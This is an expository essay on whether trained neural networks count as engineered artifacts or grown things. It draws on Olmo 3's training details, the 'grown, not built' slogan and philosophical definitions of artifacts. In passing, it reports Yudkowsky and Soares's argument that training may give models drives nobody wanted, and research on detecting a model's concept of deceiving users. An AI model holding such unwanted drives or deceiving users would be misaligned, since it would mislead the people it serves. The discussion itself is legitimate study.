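# Whether trained neural networks are engineered artifacts or grown objects

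## How a neural network is trained and why people call it grown

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers. People write the form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and so are most current programs that recognize images or transcribe speech. Because no person picks the numbers, some developers say they grow these systems. Others reply that something a company plans, pays for, tests and sells is as much a piece of engineering as a bridge.

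The dispute is partly about a word, but it also affects how people investigate a network's behavior. An engineer whose bridge doesn't do what its designers intended can consult the drawings, while a botanist studying a tomato plant has no drawings and has to experiment. Someone who wants to know why a language model gave a false answer is in a position somewhat like each of these. Which comparison is the better guide depends on what training does and on how much people decide before and during it.

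The term "trained network" means only the network after training has set its numbers. The chatbot built around it is a larger product that also includes a website, standing instructions and filters.

### One training step, by hand

A neural network contains adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer of the network takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through simple fixed functions. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the network's output. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. Changing the weights changes these probabilities.

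The smallest possible network has one weight, and its output is the weight times the input. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the input is 2, and the output should be 3. The network outputs 1, which is 2 too low. Squaring that difference gives a measured error of 4.

Gradient descent is the procedure that improves the weight. It relies on one further quantity, the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. For a weight w the error is (2w − 3)², and calculus gives its gradient as 2 × (2w − 3) × 2. At w = 0.5 that comes to −8. The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the error. The procedure therefore moves the weight in the opposite direction to the gradient, by a fraction of its size called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1:

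new weight = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

The network now outputs 2.6, and the error has dropped from 4 to 0.16. A second step changes the weight to 1.46 and reduces the error to 0.0064. Further steps bring the weight closer to 1.5, the exact answer.

A person chose the learning rate, though the finished weight contains no record of that choice. If the rate had been 0.3 instead, the first step would have raised the weight to 2.9 and the error to 7.84, and every later step would have increased the error further.

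Nobody would call this one weight "grown". A statistician who fits a straight line to data also lets a procedure set the numbers, and that is ordinary applied mathematics. But when two weights are chained so that the output is a × b × 2, any pair whose product is 1.5 gives zero error, such as 1 and 1.5, 0.5 and 3, or −1 and −1.5. If the steps are small, gradient descent ends at a positive pair when both weights start out positive and at a negative pair when both start out negative. The person who set the target specified what the network must output but not how it computes it, and with billions of weights there are an enormous number of ways to do so.

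### What people decide and what training sets

Most companies keep the details of training to themselves, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything. Its Olmo models are therefore the best place to see who decides what in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models, the largest of which have about 32 billion weights. The table uses the paper's account of the 32-billion-weight model to separate what people decided from what they left to a procedure.

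| Item | In Olmo 3 32B | Who or what settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A transformer, the usual design for language models, with 64 layers | The team, mostly following its earlier Olmo 2 |
| Data | A mix of 5.93 trillion tokens: 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% computer code, the rest mostly mathematics | The team chose sources and filters; a search chose the proportions |
| Objective | Predict the next token | The team |
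| Optimizer settings | Learning rate climbing to 0.0006 over 2,000 updates, then falling; about 8.4 million tokens per update | The team |
| Fine-tuning | Worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning | The team chose data and order; trial runs chose learning rates |
| Weights | About 32 billion numbers | Gradient descent, plus some averaging |
| Internal mechanisms | Nobody specified them | Gradient descent, within the limits of the architecture |
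| Behavioral tendencies | The team measured them afterwards | Gradient descent, under the influence of the data |

The objective corresponds to the target 3 in the worked step. During pretraining, the long first stage, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower probability means a larger error. If the model gave that token an even chance, the error is about 0.7, and if it gave it a chance of one in a hundred, the error is 4.6. No one has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

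To prepare the training data, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after filtering and removing duplicates. They sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, threw out the bottom 40 percent of each topic, and allowed the best material to appear up to seven times. To set the proportions, they trained many small models of 30 million weights, each on a different mixture, and fitted formulas that predict from a mixture how well a model will do on each of a set of test tasks. They then used a search to find the mixture with the best predicted average, so people chose the tests and set the limits but did not pick the percentages themselves.

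Some of the training conditions also came from an optimizer, so it isn't quite true that humans set the conditions and the machine does the rest. Engineers in other fields also use optimizers, for example to find the shape of a wing, but few people would say that the wing had grown.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of material. The network first imitates worked examples, then trains on pairs of answers to favor the better one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the fine-tuning data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the pretraining text. The Olmo 3 team worked largely by experiment in these stages. For the worked-example stage,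 they compared four learning rates by running them in parallel for 36 hours. They explain that the theory of these later stages, especially reinforcement learning, is too undeveloped to predict the results.

After training, developers make further decisions that don't change the weights. A company that offers a model to the public writes instructions that the model receives before the user's words, and connects the model to tools such as a search engine or a calculator. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 was trained to request such tools, but ordinary handwritten software has to carry out the requests.

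The weights, by contrast, came from a long series of automatic updates. The team pretrained the 32B model on 5.5 trillion tokens at about 8.4 million tokens per update, which makes some 656,000 updates. Across 32 billion weights, that is about 20 quadrillion separate adjustments. For the smaller 7-billion-weight model, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) gives the last step of pretraining as number 1,413,814. The whole project, from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model, took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors and would have cost about $2.75 million at market rates. Nobody reviewed the individual adjustments, and anyone who tried would have had no basis for approving or rejecting them, because a single weight has no assigned job.

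When training sets the weights, it also produces the network's internal mechanisms and behavioral tendencies. A mechanism is an arrangement of weights that leads the network to do something specific, such as continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris". Behavioral tendencies include how long its answers run and which requests it turns down.

Engineers can deliberately improve a network by changing its weights directly, without knowing what any of the weights does. The Olmo team ran the middle stage of training twice, feeding in the same kind of data in a different order. The two resulting sets of weights scored 66.8 and 65.4 on the team's group of mathematics tests. The team then averaged the two sets number by number, and the averaged model scored 69.7.

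People still deliberately influence the result, though. Before that middle stage, the model's mathematics score was 48.4. The team assembled material to improve its mathematics and code, and both improved. Choosing the architecture gives people similar control. Ai2 (2026) reported that a later model, Olmo Hybrid, trains more efficiently than Olmo 3 because its developers changed the design of its layers.

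### Who says "grown", and what they mean by it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei takes this to mean that their internal mechanisms emerge and nobody designs them directly. He compares the work to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because people set the high-level conditions but the exact structure that results is unpredictable and hard to explain. This fairly restrained use of the image places the growth inside the network, as in Olmo's table.

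Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, makes the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), but focuses on the gardener. Someone can grow a tomato plant from seed, watering and weeding it, and have no idea how the plant works.

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, went further at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, calls the technology "more akin to something grown than something made". He describes combining the right starting conditions, sticking a scaffold in the ground, and getting something too complex for anyone to have designed. This is close to Amodei's view, but Clark also tells his audience that they are dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and "creature" implies much more than "grown". He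 explains in a preamble that his argument does not require the systems to be conscious. He is frightened because something very complex happens inside them that people can neither fully explain nor predict. He therefore argues for public pressure on AI companies to disclose what they know.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest version of the claim that neural networks are grown. They argue that building superhuman AI with present methods will cause human extinction. The second chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". Its online companion, *Grown, Not Crafted*, contrasts modern AI with "traditional handcrafted software" and denies that it is just another machine. They argue that developers lack control over AI because it is grown. In their *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*,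 they write that AI developers play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer working from first principles. They say gradient descent favors whatever mechanism most easily improves scores, and that mechanism may bring drives that nobody wanted.

The comparison with natural selection is partly overstated. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another page of the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an optimizer as adjusting the numbers "by trial and error". That is how people find learning rates and data mixtures, but in the worked step above, the gradient gave the right direction the first time. Mutation produces variants blindly, and selection sorts them afterwards. Natural selection also has no goal, whereas developers may discard the worst 40 percent of their web pages because they want a model that is good at algebra. A plant breeder, who selects for a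 particular trait without knowing the plant's chemistry, would be a closer comparison, though a breeder still has to wait for variants to appear. The analogy does hold for the mechanism, since people reward outputs and the structure that produces them is whatever training happened to find.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point to a limit of the biological comparison in "Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species," from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that natural selection works on a small genome, which then has to produce an entire brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. The comparison to a tomato has a similar limit. A tomato seed contains inherited instructions for the plant, while an untrained network normally starts from random weights and learns nearly everything from data that people collected.

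*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a paper against attributing sentience to AI, raises a more basic objection, which is that an embryo builds its own body, while training changes numbers held on existing hardware and leaves the hardware as it was. The objection is correct. Even the number of weights stayed the same in Olmo 3, which had 32 billion before the first update and after the last. "Grown" is therefore literally false, but Clark says "akin" and Amodei says "a bit like", so conceding the point does not weaken either comparison much. The literal reading is harmful only when someone concludes from it, with no further argument, that a network is alive or has interests of its own.

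### Three claims that the slogan runs together

The slogan "grown, not built" makes at least three separate claims about a neural network: that nobody wrote its mechanism, that nobody understands it, and that nobody can predict what it will do. People who use the slogan tend to shift between these claims, which are logically independent. A bank may depend on forty-year-old software that somebody wrote but nobody now understands. Physiologists understand how a heart pumps, though nobody wrote its mechanism. Babylonian astronomers used old records to predict lunar eclipses without knowing what caused them, while a physicist who understands dice still cannot predict a throw.

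The claim that nobody wrote the mechanism is the best supported of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the readable code, which is the machinery for adjusting the numbers, from the AI that results. The Olmo team can show anyone every line of its training code, and none of them specifies how to do long division. People did design part of the structure, though. In three of every four layers of Olmo 3, for example, the team limited the calculation for each token to a stretch of 4,096 tokens to reduce computation. The architecture restricts which mechanisms are possible but doesn't determine which one the network learns. Unlike the other two claims, this one is permanent, because no later discovery about a network can make it true that someone designed its weights.

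"Nobody understands it" can refer to how a neural network is trained or to how the trained model works inside. Yudkowsky and Soares think much of the quarreling comes from this ambiguity, because engineers take the sentence to be about training, which they know a great deal about, and become indignant. The blogger segyges makes the same distinction, knowing that the model consists of matrices and how training produced them, but not how the matrices produce a poem. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the title question with a flat "No". They reject the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 statement to the US government that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. They are right to reject it, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* was still reporting in September 2026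 that AI makers do not know exactly how their models think.

But a flat "No" goes too far the other way. Interpretability, the research that explains a network's behavior by examining its internal activity, had partial results well before then. Quanta Magazine credited its early efforts with helping to explain how language models represent concepts and carry out certain simple tasks. According to the summary of Wiblin's July 2025 interview with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, researchers can detect concepts in a model's internal activity, from the Golden Gate Bridge to the option of deceiving the user, but nobody can know everything a model is thinking all the time. How well researchers understand these networks is a matter of degree and changes from year to year, so this part of the slogan needs a date.

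Whether anyone can predict a network depends on what they are trying to predict. As segyges observes, nobody can read the training code and work out which poem the model will write; one has to run it. Average performance can be easier to predict. In November 2026 Ai2 released five small models trained to a common recipe, and according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, a trend line through the four smaller ones predicted the test average of the largest to within 0.3 points. The smallest model averaged 27.4 and the largest 56.5, so the error could have been much larger. This is only one prediction, and a short extrapolation, since the largest model is about twice the size of the next. But the whole method of building Olmo 3 relied on forecasts of this kind. The team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to the one with 32 billion.

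The method has known gaps. Small models do no better than chance on many tests in mathematics and code, so their scores on those tests can't be used to predict a larger model's performance. Ettinger and colleagues got around this by measuring the probability a small model assigns to the correct answer, which rises smoothly before the model can produce that answer itself. Clark tells the Berkeley audience both that the systems are somewhat unpredictable and that "the scaling laws delivered on their promise", meaning the rules by which performance improves with computing power and data. These claims are consistent because the first concerns particular cases and the second concerns the average. Describing networks only as "unpredictable" omits this distinction, which is most of what someone needs to consider when deciding whether to rely on a network for a particular job.

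Yudkowsky and Soares make the further claim that training produces drives nobody asked for. This claim needs evidence about how particular networks behave, because the fact that nobody wrote the weights does not establish it.

Once these claims are separated, the slogan settles little by itself, and the reader has three questions to judge. The first is whether a trained network is an artifact at all. A commenter under the forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* counts trained models as engineered artifacts, but groups them with plant cultivars and most pharmaceutical drugs rather than with planes and bridges, because nobody can readily explain why they behave as they do. Philosophers of technology have stricter tests, including the dual-nature thesis, which holds that a technical artifact is both a designed physical structure and the bearer of a function that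 depends on human intentions. The second question is whether, if people intended the whole network but none of its parts, the functions of the network and its parts come from the designers, the users, or the history of training. The third is whether a network is better suited to the methods an engineer uses to check a product against its requirements or those a biologist uses to find out how an organism works.

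## Checking a trained network against definitions of an artifact

Philosophers use "artifact" for anything people make on purpose, from paper clips to power stations. A trained network seems to qualify. For example, Ai2 set out to make a language model and produced Olmo 3. But philosophers wrote their definitions with beds, hammers and screwdrivers in mind, and whoever decides what a screwdriver is for usually decides its shape too. With a network, people decide the purpose and leave most of the shape to gradient descent. Whether the network still counts as an artifact depends on how much of the shape a definition requires its maker to have chosen.

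### Where a thing's changes come from

Aristotle, in *Physics Book 2 (part 1)*, separates things that exist by nature, such as animals, plants, earth and fire, from products of art, such as a bed or a coat. "Art" here covers any skilled making. A natural thing has within itself a source of motion and rest, where motion includes growing, shrinking and altering. A bed has no such source. It can rot or burn, but only because it is made of wood. Aristotle repeats an earlier thinker Antiphon's argument that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed.

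A finished network counts as an artifact, like the bed. Using it does not change its weights, and changing them takes another run of training. The weights do change during training, which is why people call it "growth". But the rule for changing them is in a separate program that people wrote, and people also supplied the data and the measure of error. An acorn needs soil and water, but nothing outside it determines how each cell should develop. Reinforcement learning comes nearest to an exception, because the network learns from its own answers, but a separate program still makes the adjustments.

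Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies the contrast to advanced AI systems and calls them complex artifacts, because people impose their ends from outside through design, training and deployment. Hardware is the material for computing infrastructure, the infrastructure for trained models, and the models for the services that customers use, and people can impose a different end at each layer. On this account, systems that modify themselves can still be artifacts, provided they do so within limits that people set. This proviso matters because a network that chose when to retrain itself, and on what, would have something much closer to an inner source of change than any bed has. It would be odd to call such a network a product of art merely because a person started it, since a breeder also starts a foal, which is a natural thing.

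This establishes that a present-day trained network isn't natural. It is harder to say whether it is a product of art in the full sense. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Aristotle locates the origin of a crafted thing in its form as the maker has it in mind. A carpenter has the bed in mind before making it. The Olmo 3 team had the network's 64 layers and a schedule of learning rates in mind, but none of the 32 billion parameter values that training produced.

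### Matching a description in the maker's intention

Risto Hilpinen's entry *Artifact* (1999) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a less demanding definition. An artifact is an object that someone intentionally made for a certain purpose. Among Hilpinen's conditions, the object's existence and some of its properties must depend on its author's intention to make a certain kind of thing. The object must also satisfy at least one description in that intention that names a kind of thing, and the author must accept that it does. "Chair" names a kind because people can count chairs, whereas nobody can say how many "red things" a room contains.

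Olmo 3 easily meets all of these conditions. "Language model" names a countable kind, Ai2 intended to make one, and the result is one. The network would not exist if nobody had started the training run. The team also accepted and rejected results along the way, as when it chose the averaged weights over either of the original sets. If the learning rate is so high that training only increases the error, the result fits no description that anyone had in mind, and Hilpinen would call it scrap.

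A trained network meets the success condition because the condition requires the object to fit only some description in the intention. Hilpinen observes that the actual character of an artifact is always much richer than the intended one. A potter who means to make a one-liter jug doesn't plan where each pore will be. On this view, the values of the network's weights are the same kind of unplanned detail.

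The comparison is slightly misleading, because pores hardly affect how a jug pours, while everything useful that a network does depends on its weights. Hilpinen distinguishes the properties that matter for an object's purpose, such as a hammer's weight, from those that usually don't, such as its color. A maker's intention normally includes the properties that the maker thinks matter. A network's makers know that the weights matter, but they can't say which values they want except by pointing to the scores they hope for. So the network technically meets the success condition, but its makers' intention is least specific about the properties that make it useful.

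For Hilpinen, an object's dependence on someone's intentions comes in degrees, and so does authorship. He borrows a scale from the thirteenth-century philosopher Bonaventure, who ranked the ways of making a book. A scribe only copies, a compiler combines other people's texts without adding anything, a commentator adds explanations, and an author writes mainly his own work. The people who train a language model resemble the compiler more than the author. They select trillions of tokens that others wrote and decide the proportions, and an automatic procedure does the composing. They are still the network's authors to some degree, which is enough to meet the definition.

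### Structure and function together

The dual-nature thesis comes from a research program at Delft University of Technology. In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) distinguish two ways of describing the world, one in terms of physical objects and causes, the other in terms of agents who represent things and act on purpose. They argue that describing a technical artifact requires both. A complete physical description of a screwdriver's steel need not mention that the screwdriver is for driving screws, or that it does so badly, while a description of people's purposes leaves out the physical structure needed to turn a screw. They conclude that a technical artifact is a designed physical structure that realizes a function, and that the function depends on human intentions.

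A trained network meets the part of the definition about purposes. People say that it translates well or summarizes badly, and these judgments make sense only relative to something they want from it. The words "physical" and "designed" are both harder to apply.

Kroes and Meijers themselves raise the difficulty with "physical". They write that technical artifacts always seem to be "kickable", whereas socially made things such as universities and codes of law are not. Computer programs seem to share some features with each group, a problem they leave for their research program to investigate. A trained network also shares features with each. On any one machine, it is a physical pattern of electrical states in memory chips. But a thousand machines can run the same network, and it survives the destruction of any one of them, much as a law survives the burning of one copy.

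There are at least two ways around this. Hilpinen allows an artifact to be a type with many instances, as the paper clip is, and a network could be such a type. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, adapts the dual-nature distinction to machine learning by counting "virtual" components as structure. The structure of an AI system then includes the training data, the optimizing program, the learned model and the procedures people use to coordinate them. Its functions divide into tasks, such as classifying an application, and goals outside the system, such as approving a mortgage. Ratti acknowledges in a note that Kroes had stressed the material nature of the structure. Dropping the requirement that an artifact be kickable seems to lose little, since most people would call a spreadsheet program a piece of technology without asking where it is.

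The word "designed" is harder to relax, and here a trained network fits worse than the ordinary programs that gave Kroes and Meijers pause. A spreadsheet program isn't a tangible object either, but somebody wrote each of its lines to do something. The Olmo team designed the arrangement of the layers and left the contents to training. The network has a designed structure if it is enough that somebody designed the structure so that training could make it useful, but not if somebody must have designed it down to its working parts. The examples Kroes and Meijers give, which are screwdrivers, spectrographs and skyscrapers, satisfy both readings.

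In *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, published in the same issue of the journal, the philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham (2002) praises the project but questions every word of its title. He finds "technical artifact" redundant, because every artifact comes from some technique, and suggests "engineered artifact". He would replace "nature" with "character", since Aristotle denied that artifacts have natures and no later sense of the word suits them much better. He also worries that the two sides may be a leftover of Descartes's division between mind and body, in which case the well-known objections to that division would apply to them too. Finally, he asks why there should be only two, since one side covers physical, chemical, structural and dynamic characteristics and the other covers intentions, functions, uses and adaptations.

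"Why only two?" is the question that matters for neural networks, because treating structure as a single category hides differences between the parts of a running network. The chips are designed down to the last transistor, the architecture is designed in outline, and the weights are not designed. Mitcham also suspected that designing and using a tool might differ from designing and using a computer, and trained networks support his suspicion. His substitute term doesn't help, however, because people disagree about whether a trained network is an *engineered* artifact.

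### Running water, Jupiter and a driftwood raft

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, try to combine the common beliefs that artifacts are things with functions and that artifacts are not natural. They reach their final definition after rejecting two others as inadequate.

They call the first definition "useful material". An object is an artifact if handling it is part of a use plan and people can justifiably ascribe to it, as a function, the capacity that the plan relies on. A use plan is a series of actions for reaching a goal, such as making coffee by filling a filter with grounds and pouring in water. Designers work out the plan and communicate it to others. Their ICE theory addresses when an ascription is justified. The definition improves on the idea that each artifact has one essential function, because an aspirin tablet can be a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner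 in another.

The definition also makes running water an artifact. Engineers who run a nuclear power station have a well-tested plan for using river water to carry away heat, which makes the water a cooling agent. For someone washing their hair, it is a cleaning agent. The definition doesn't require anyone to have made or altered the object. Houkes and Vermaas extend this to planets, which space agencies use to accelerate probes, and to taxi drivers, whom passengers use to get from the airport to a hotel. A trained network also qualifies, since companies publish instructions for using theirs. But the definition can't settle whether the network is more like a machine or more like a plant, because the water that cools the data center qualifies too.

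The "human-made" definition is meant to restore the difference between the river and the dam. It counts an object as an artifact if an agent intentionally produced it for some purpose. But "produced" is hard to define. If it means working something up from raw materials, then a raft that a castaway ties together from driftwood isn't an artifact, because the castaway only assembled it. If it means physically changing something in the course of serving a purpose, then Jupiter is an artifact, because a probe that swings past the planet very slightly alters its orbit. Excluding Jupiter on the grounds that this change is a side effect requires separating the intentions that count in production from those that don't. For example, a company may build telephones to gain market share, but people don't classify telephones by that purpose.

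Houkes and Vermaas describe a further danger, which they call collapse: a definition of artifacts as human-made can turn back into a definition of artifacts as useful material. If a definition requires only that an artifact come into existence through someone's intention, then an engineer who includes river water in a plan brings a cooling agent into existence, even if the water was already there. They show that an early version of Hilpinen's condition, from 1992, allows this reading. To exclude the river water, the definition has to require that production involve physical work.

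Training raises few problems here. Unlike the nudge to Jupiter, the change to the weights is the aim of the process. Training also starts from random numbers that nobody could have used for anything, so the useful object didn't exist beforehand in the way the river did. The people who train a network still produce it even though a program carries out the training, just as a potter makes a jug even though the kiln does things the potter can't do by hand.

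Another fault of the human-made definition is that it permanently defines a thing by what its first maker wanted. People routinely use language models in ways their developers never considered, much as doctors found a second use for aspirin. Houkes and Vermaas therefore propose a third definition, "produced to use", which has two conditions. An agent must have intentionally produced the object for some purpose, which separates artifacts from natural things. The object must also figure in a use plan that someone constructed and communicated, which determines what kind of artifact it is. The purpose in the use plan may differ from the one the object was produced for.

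A trained network satisfies this definition as soon as anybody has a plan for using it. The small networks that the Olmo team trained to compare data mixtures satisfy it too, even though they were never meant for the public to chat with. Houkes and Vermaas admit that a satisfactory analysis of production is "still in its infancy", so the definition depends on an unfinished notion. This is less of a problem for trained networks, because training counts as production under every version of the notion that they consider plausible.

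### How much of the structure the maker has to intend

A purpose alone does not make something an artifact, as running water shows. Someone must have made it, and the maker's intention must have had some effect on what it is like. But a definition that required the maker to intend the whole working structure would exclude too much. Medieval swords are clearly artifacts, but the smiths who made them knew nothing about the crystals that made the edge hard, without which the sword was useless. They intended a hard edge and knew they could produce one by heating the blade and plunging it into water.

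In 2003, Amie Thomasson proposed a condition that falls between these extremes. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the maker must have a substantive idea of what things of that kind are like, intend to realize it by imposing the relevant features on the object, and largely succeed. Whether a trained network meets this condition depends on which features are relevant to being a language model. The Olmo team had an idea of a model that takes in text, has layers of a certain design and predicts tokens well, and it imposed those features. But it had no idea of the internal mechanism by which the model does long division and did not impose it, so the model fails the condition if that mechanism is a relevant feature. It is more reasonable not to count the mechanism, because two networks with different mechanisms are both language models, just as two blades with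 different crystals are both swords. Thomasson herself says that the relevant features include how people are supposed to treat a thing, as well as its function and shape.

A circuit from the 1990s provides a test case much smaller than a language model. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a chip that could distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone with no external components and no clock (Elektor, *Circuit Shorts*, 2021). An engineer would normally want a clock, because distinguishing two frequencies requires measuring how fast a signal repeats. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson describes using an evolutionary procedure to configure a chip whose internal connections a user can reset by loading new data. The procedure loaded each candidate configuration onto the physical chip, measured how well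 it performed, and copied the better ones with changes.

Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* reports that the chip was more or less echoing its input at generation 220 and was somewhat sensitive to the lower tone by about generation 650. After just over 4,000 generations, it output zero volts for the low tone and five volts for the high tone, without fail.

The evolved circuit occupied a ten-by-ten array of cells. Thompson could fix many of them at a constant value without affecting performance, so those were idle. But fixing certain other cells made performance worse, even though they had no path through the wiring to the working part of the circuit. They presumably acted through some physical influence between neighboring parts that wiring diagrams leave out. A conventional designer would not have relied on this influence and might well have tried to suppress it.

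Thompson's chip is an artifact by any sensible standard. He wanted a tone discriminator, arranged for one to evolve, tested it and accepted it. Nobody chose how its hundred cells would work, and nobody could explain what some of them do. Since the chip is still an artifact, the same lack of choice and understanding can't be enough to disqualify a network. If anything, biological language fits the chip better than it fits a network, because blind variation and selection produced the chip.

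The antennas on NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006, are a related case. Engineers specified what the antenna had to do and how large it could be, and an evolutionary program tried out shapes in simulation. The result was a piece of bent wire that looks like a mangled paper clip, a shape no engineer would have drawn. But somebody still had to build it, and whoever bent the wire intended every angle.

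This last detail is a problem for the idea that a "grown" thing is one whose structure nobody intended. Nobody intended the structure of the first antenna design, but the people who built antennas from it intended each one to have that structure. Similarly, no one intended the 32 billion numbers when gradient descent first produced them, but a company that copies the file to a thousand machines intends those numbers and checks that none has changed. Copying the network doesn't help the company understand it. The company is in the position of Bonaventure's scribe, who means to write every word on the page but thought of none of them.

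So networks lack something narrower than an intended structure, namely parts that someone chose for what each would contribute. An engineer makes a beam thicker because of the load it will carry. The weights of a network, the cells of Thompson's chip and the bends in the wire are as they are because the whole scored well, and no one had a reason for any particular one. This makes them different from the parts of a bridge, even when they are copied. But of the definitions, only the strictest reading of the dual-nature thesis requires that an artifact's parts be chosen for what each contributes.

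### Wheat, dogs and grapes

In the LessWrong essay *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, Ruby (2026) accepts that AI is technology but denies that it is the same sort of technology as cars. Ruby defines a technological artifact as anything that humans have designed or shaped to suit their desires and needs, which includes irrigation canals and dogs but not natural rivers or wolves. Ruby calls a technology "built" only if each part has a reason and an engineer could, given time, explain them all, which is true of cars but not of wheat.

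This usefully corrects the slogan "grown, not built", which suggests that growing and making exclude each other. A commenter on an earlier post had grouped trained models with plant cultivars while still calling them engineered artifacts, and Ruby's definition allows this too. But the definition is so broad that we learn little about a trained network from the fact that it qualifies.

Breeding does resemble training in the respect that matters most to the slogan, which is that breeders choose by results. People turned wolves into dogs and wild grasses into wheat thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, by letting the animals and plants they liked reproduce. They intended to produce docile dogs and fat grains, but they didn't design the biology behind those traits. The developers who kept the averaged weights because of a mathematics score did something similar, and they couldn't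 have said which weights made the difference either.

A forum post from early 2022, *Building cars we don’t understand*, distinguishes growing from building solely by whether people know how the thing is produced. By this standard, a factory run entirely by robots would still build cars, because people designed every step, whereas an apple tree grows apples by a process that people barely understand. Growing a car would mean producing one without knowing how. One reader replied that horses are already growable cars, and that nobody knows how to make a car either, because there are too many steps for any one person to know.

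The reader's second point is weaker than it sounds. No single person can make a car, but for each part, somebody knows why it has its shape. Nobody at any stage of making a network knew why its mechanism for long division has the form it does. The post's criterion should also be limited to knowledge that went into the making, since explaining a network afterwards wouldn't turn it into something built.

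In other respects breeding is a poor guide. Breeders start with organisms that already have biological functions. Wheat's wild ancestors, for example, fed and reproduced themselves for no one's benefit. A network has no comparable history, since it begins as random numbers. In *Seedless Grapes*, the social scientist Dan Sperber (2007) holds that domesticated species have biological, cultural and artifactual functions at the same time. A seedless grape can't reproduce through its fruit in the usual way. But, as the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry retells the argument, the fruit still attracts humans, who spread the plant by planting cuttings, so the grape serves people by serving its own reproduction, and vice versa.

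The same is not true of networks, because a network is not an organism that grows and reproduces, and so has no biological function for the artifactual one to merge with. People do copy a popular model more often, so its appeal spreads it, rather as sweetness spreads the vine. But a vine largely produces the new vine itself, whereas a file-transfer program does all the copying of a network.

An individual animal may not be a human product even if its breed partly is. Many dogs come from matings that no one planned, and the mustangs of the American West descend from domestic horses, although nobody bred any particular mustang. In contrast, each trained network exists because somebody started a training run or set up a program to start it.

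The table compares the verdicts for a trained network, a foal that a breeder planned and water in a river. Thompson's chip gets the same verdict as the network in every row.

| Definition | Trained network | Planned foal | River water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of art: no inner source of change | Artifact | Natural | Natural |
| Satisfies a description in its maker's intention | Artifact | Artifact, with a low degree of authorship | Not an artifact |
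| Designed physical structure with an intended function | Artifact only if designing part of the structure is enough | Doubtful, as nobody designed its body | Not an artifact |
| Useful material | Artifact | Artifact | Artifact, for anyone with a plan for using it |
| Human-made | Artifact | Artifact, if arranging a mating is production | Not an artifact |
| Produced to use | Artifact, given a plan for using it | The same, with the same doubt about production | Not an artifact |

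On most of these definitions, the foal is harder to classify than the network. People who compare networks to bred animals usually want to make networks seem less like machines. The comparison does make the way people arrive at the weights seem less like building a machine. But on the question of whether a network is an artifact, it mostly shows that there is much less to dispute than with a horse.

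### The continuum between natural and artificial

All of this assumes that the line between artifacts and natural things is worth drawing, which Sperber denied. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides the standard definition into three requirements and finds that each is a matter of degree. The first is that someone made the object intentionally. But a path that people wear between the kitchen and the vegetable garden without meaning to may be identical to one that someone made by walking up and down on purpose. The second is that someone modified the material. When a shell from the beach becomes a paperweight, it is hard to say whether carrying it home, washing it or polishing it modified it. A stone used as a hammer gradually becomes round through use. The third is that the object has a purpose, and Sperber's grapes show that biological and human purposes can overlap.

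Sperber concluded that "artifact" can't be usefully defined as a theoretical term and that the social sciences can do without it. The anthropologist Daniel Miller also saw little point in systematically separating the natural from the artificial, except to study how people use the words, as when a shop labels a product "natural" because it lacks a single dye. Others have responded by adding categories. Hilpinen uses "naturefact" for a natural object that people use without changing it and "residue" for by-products such as a tailor's scraps, and he allows for degrees of artifactuality.

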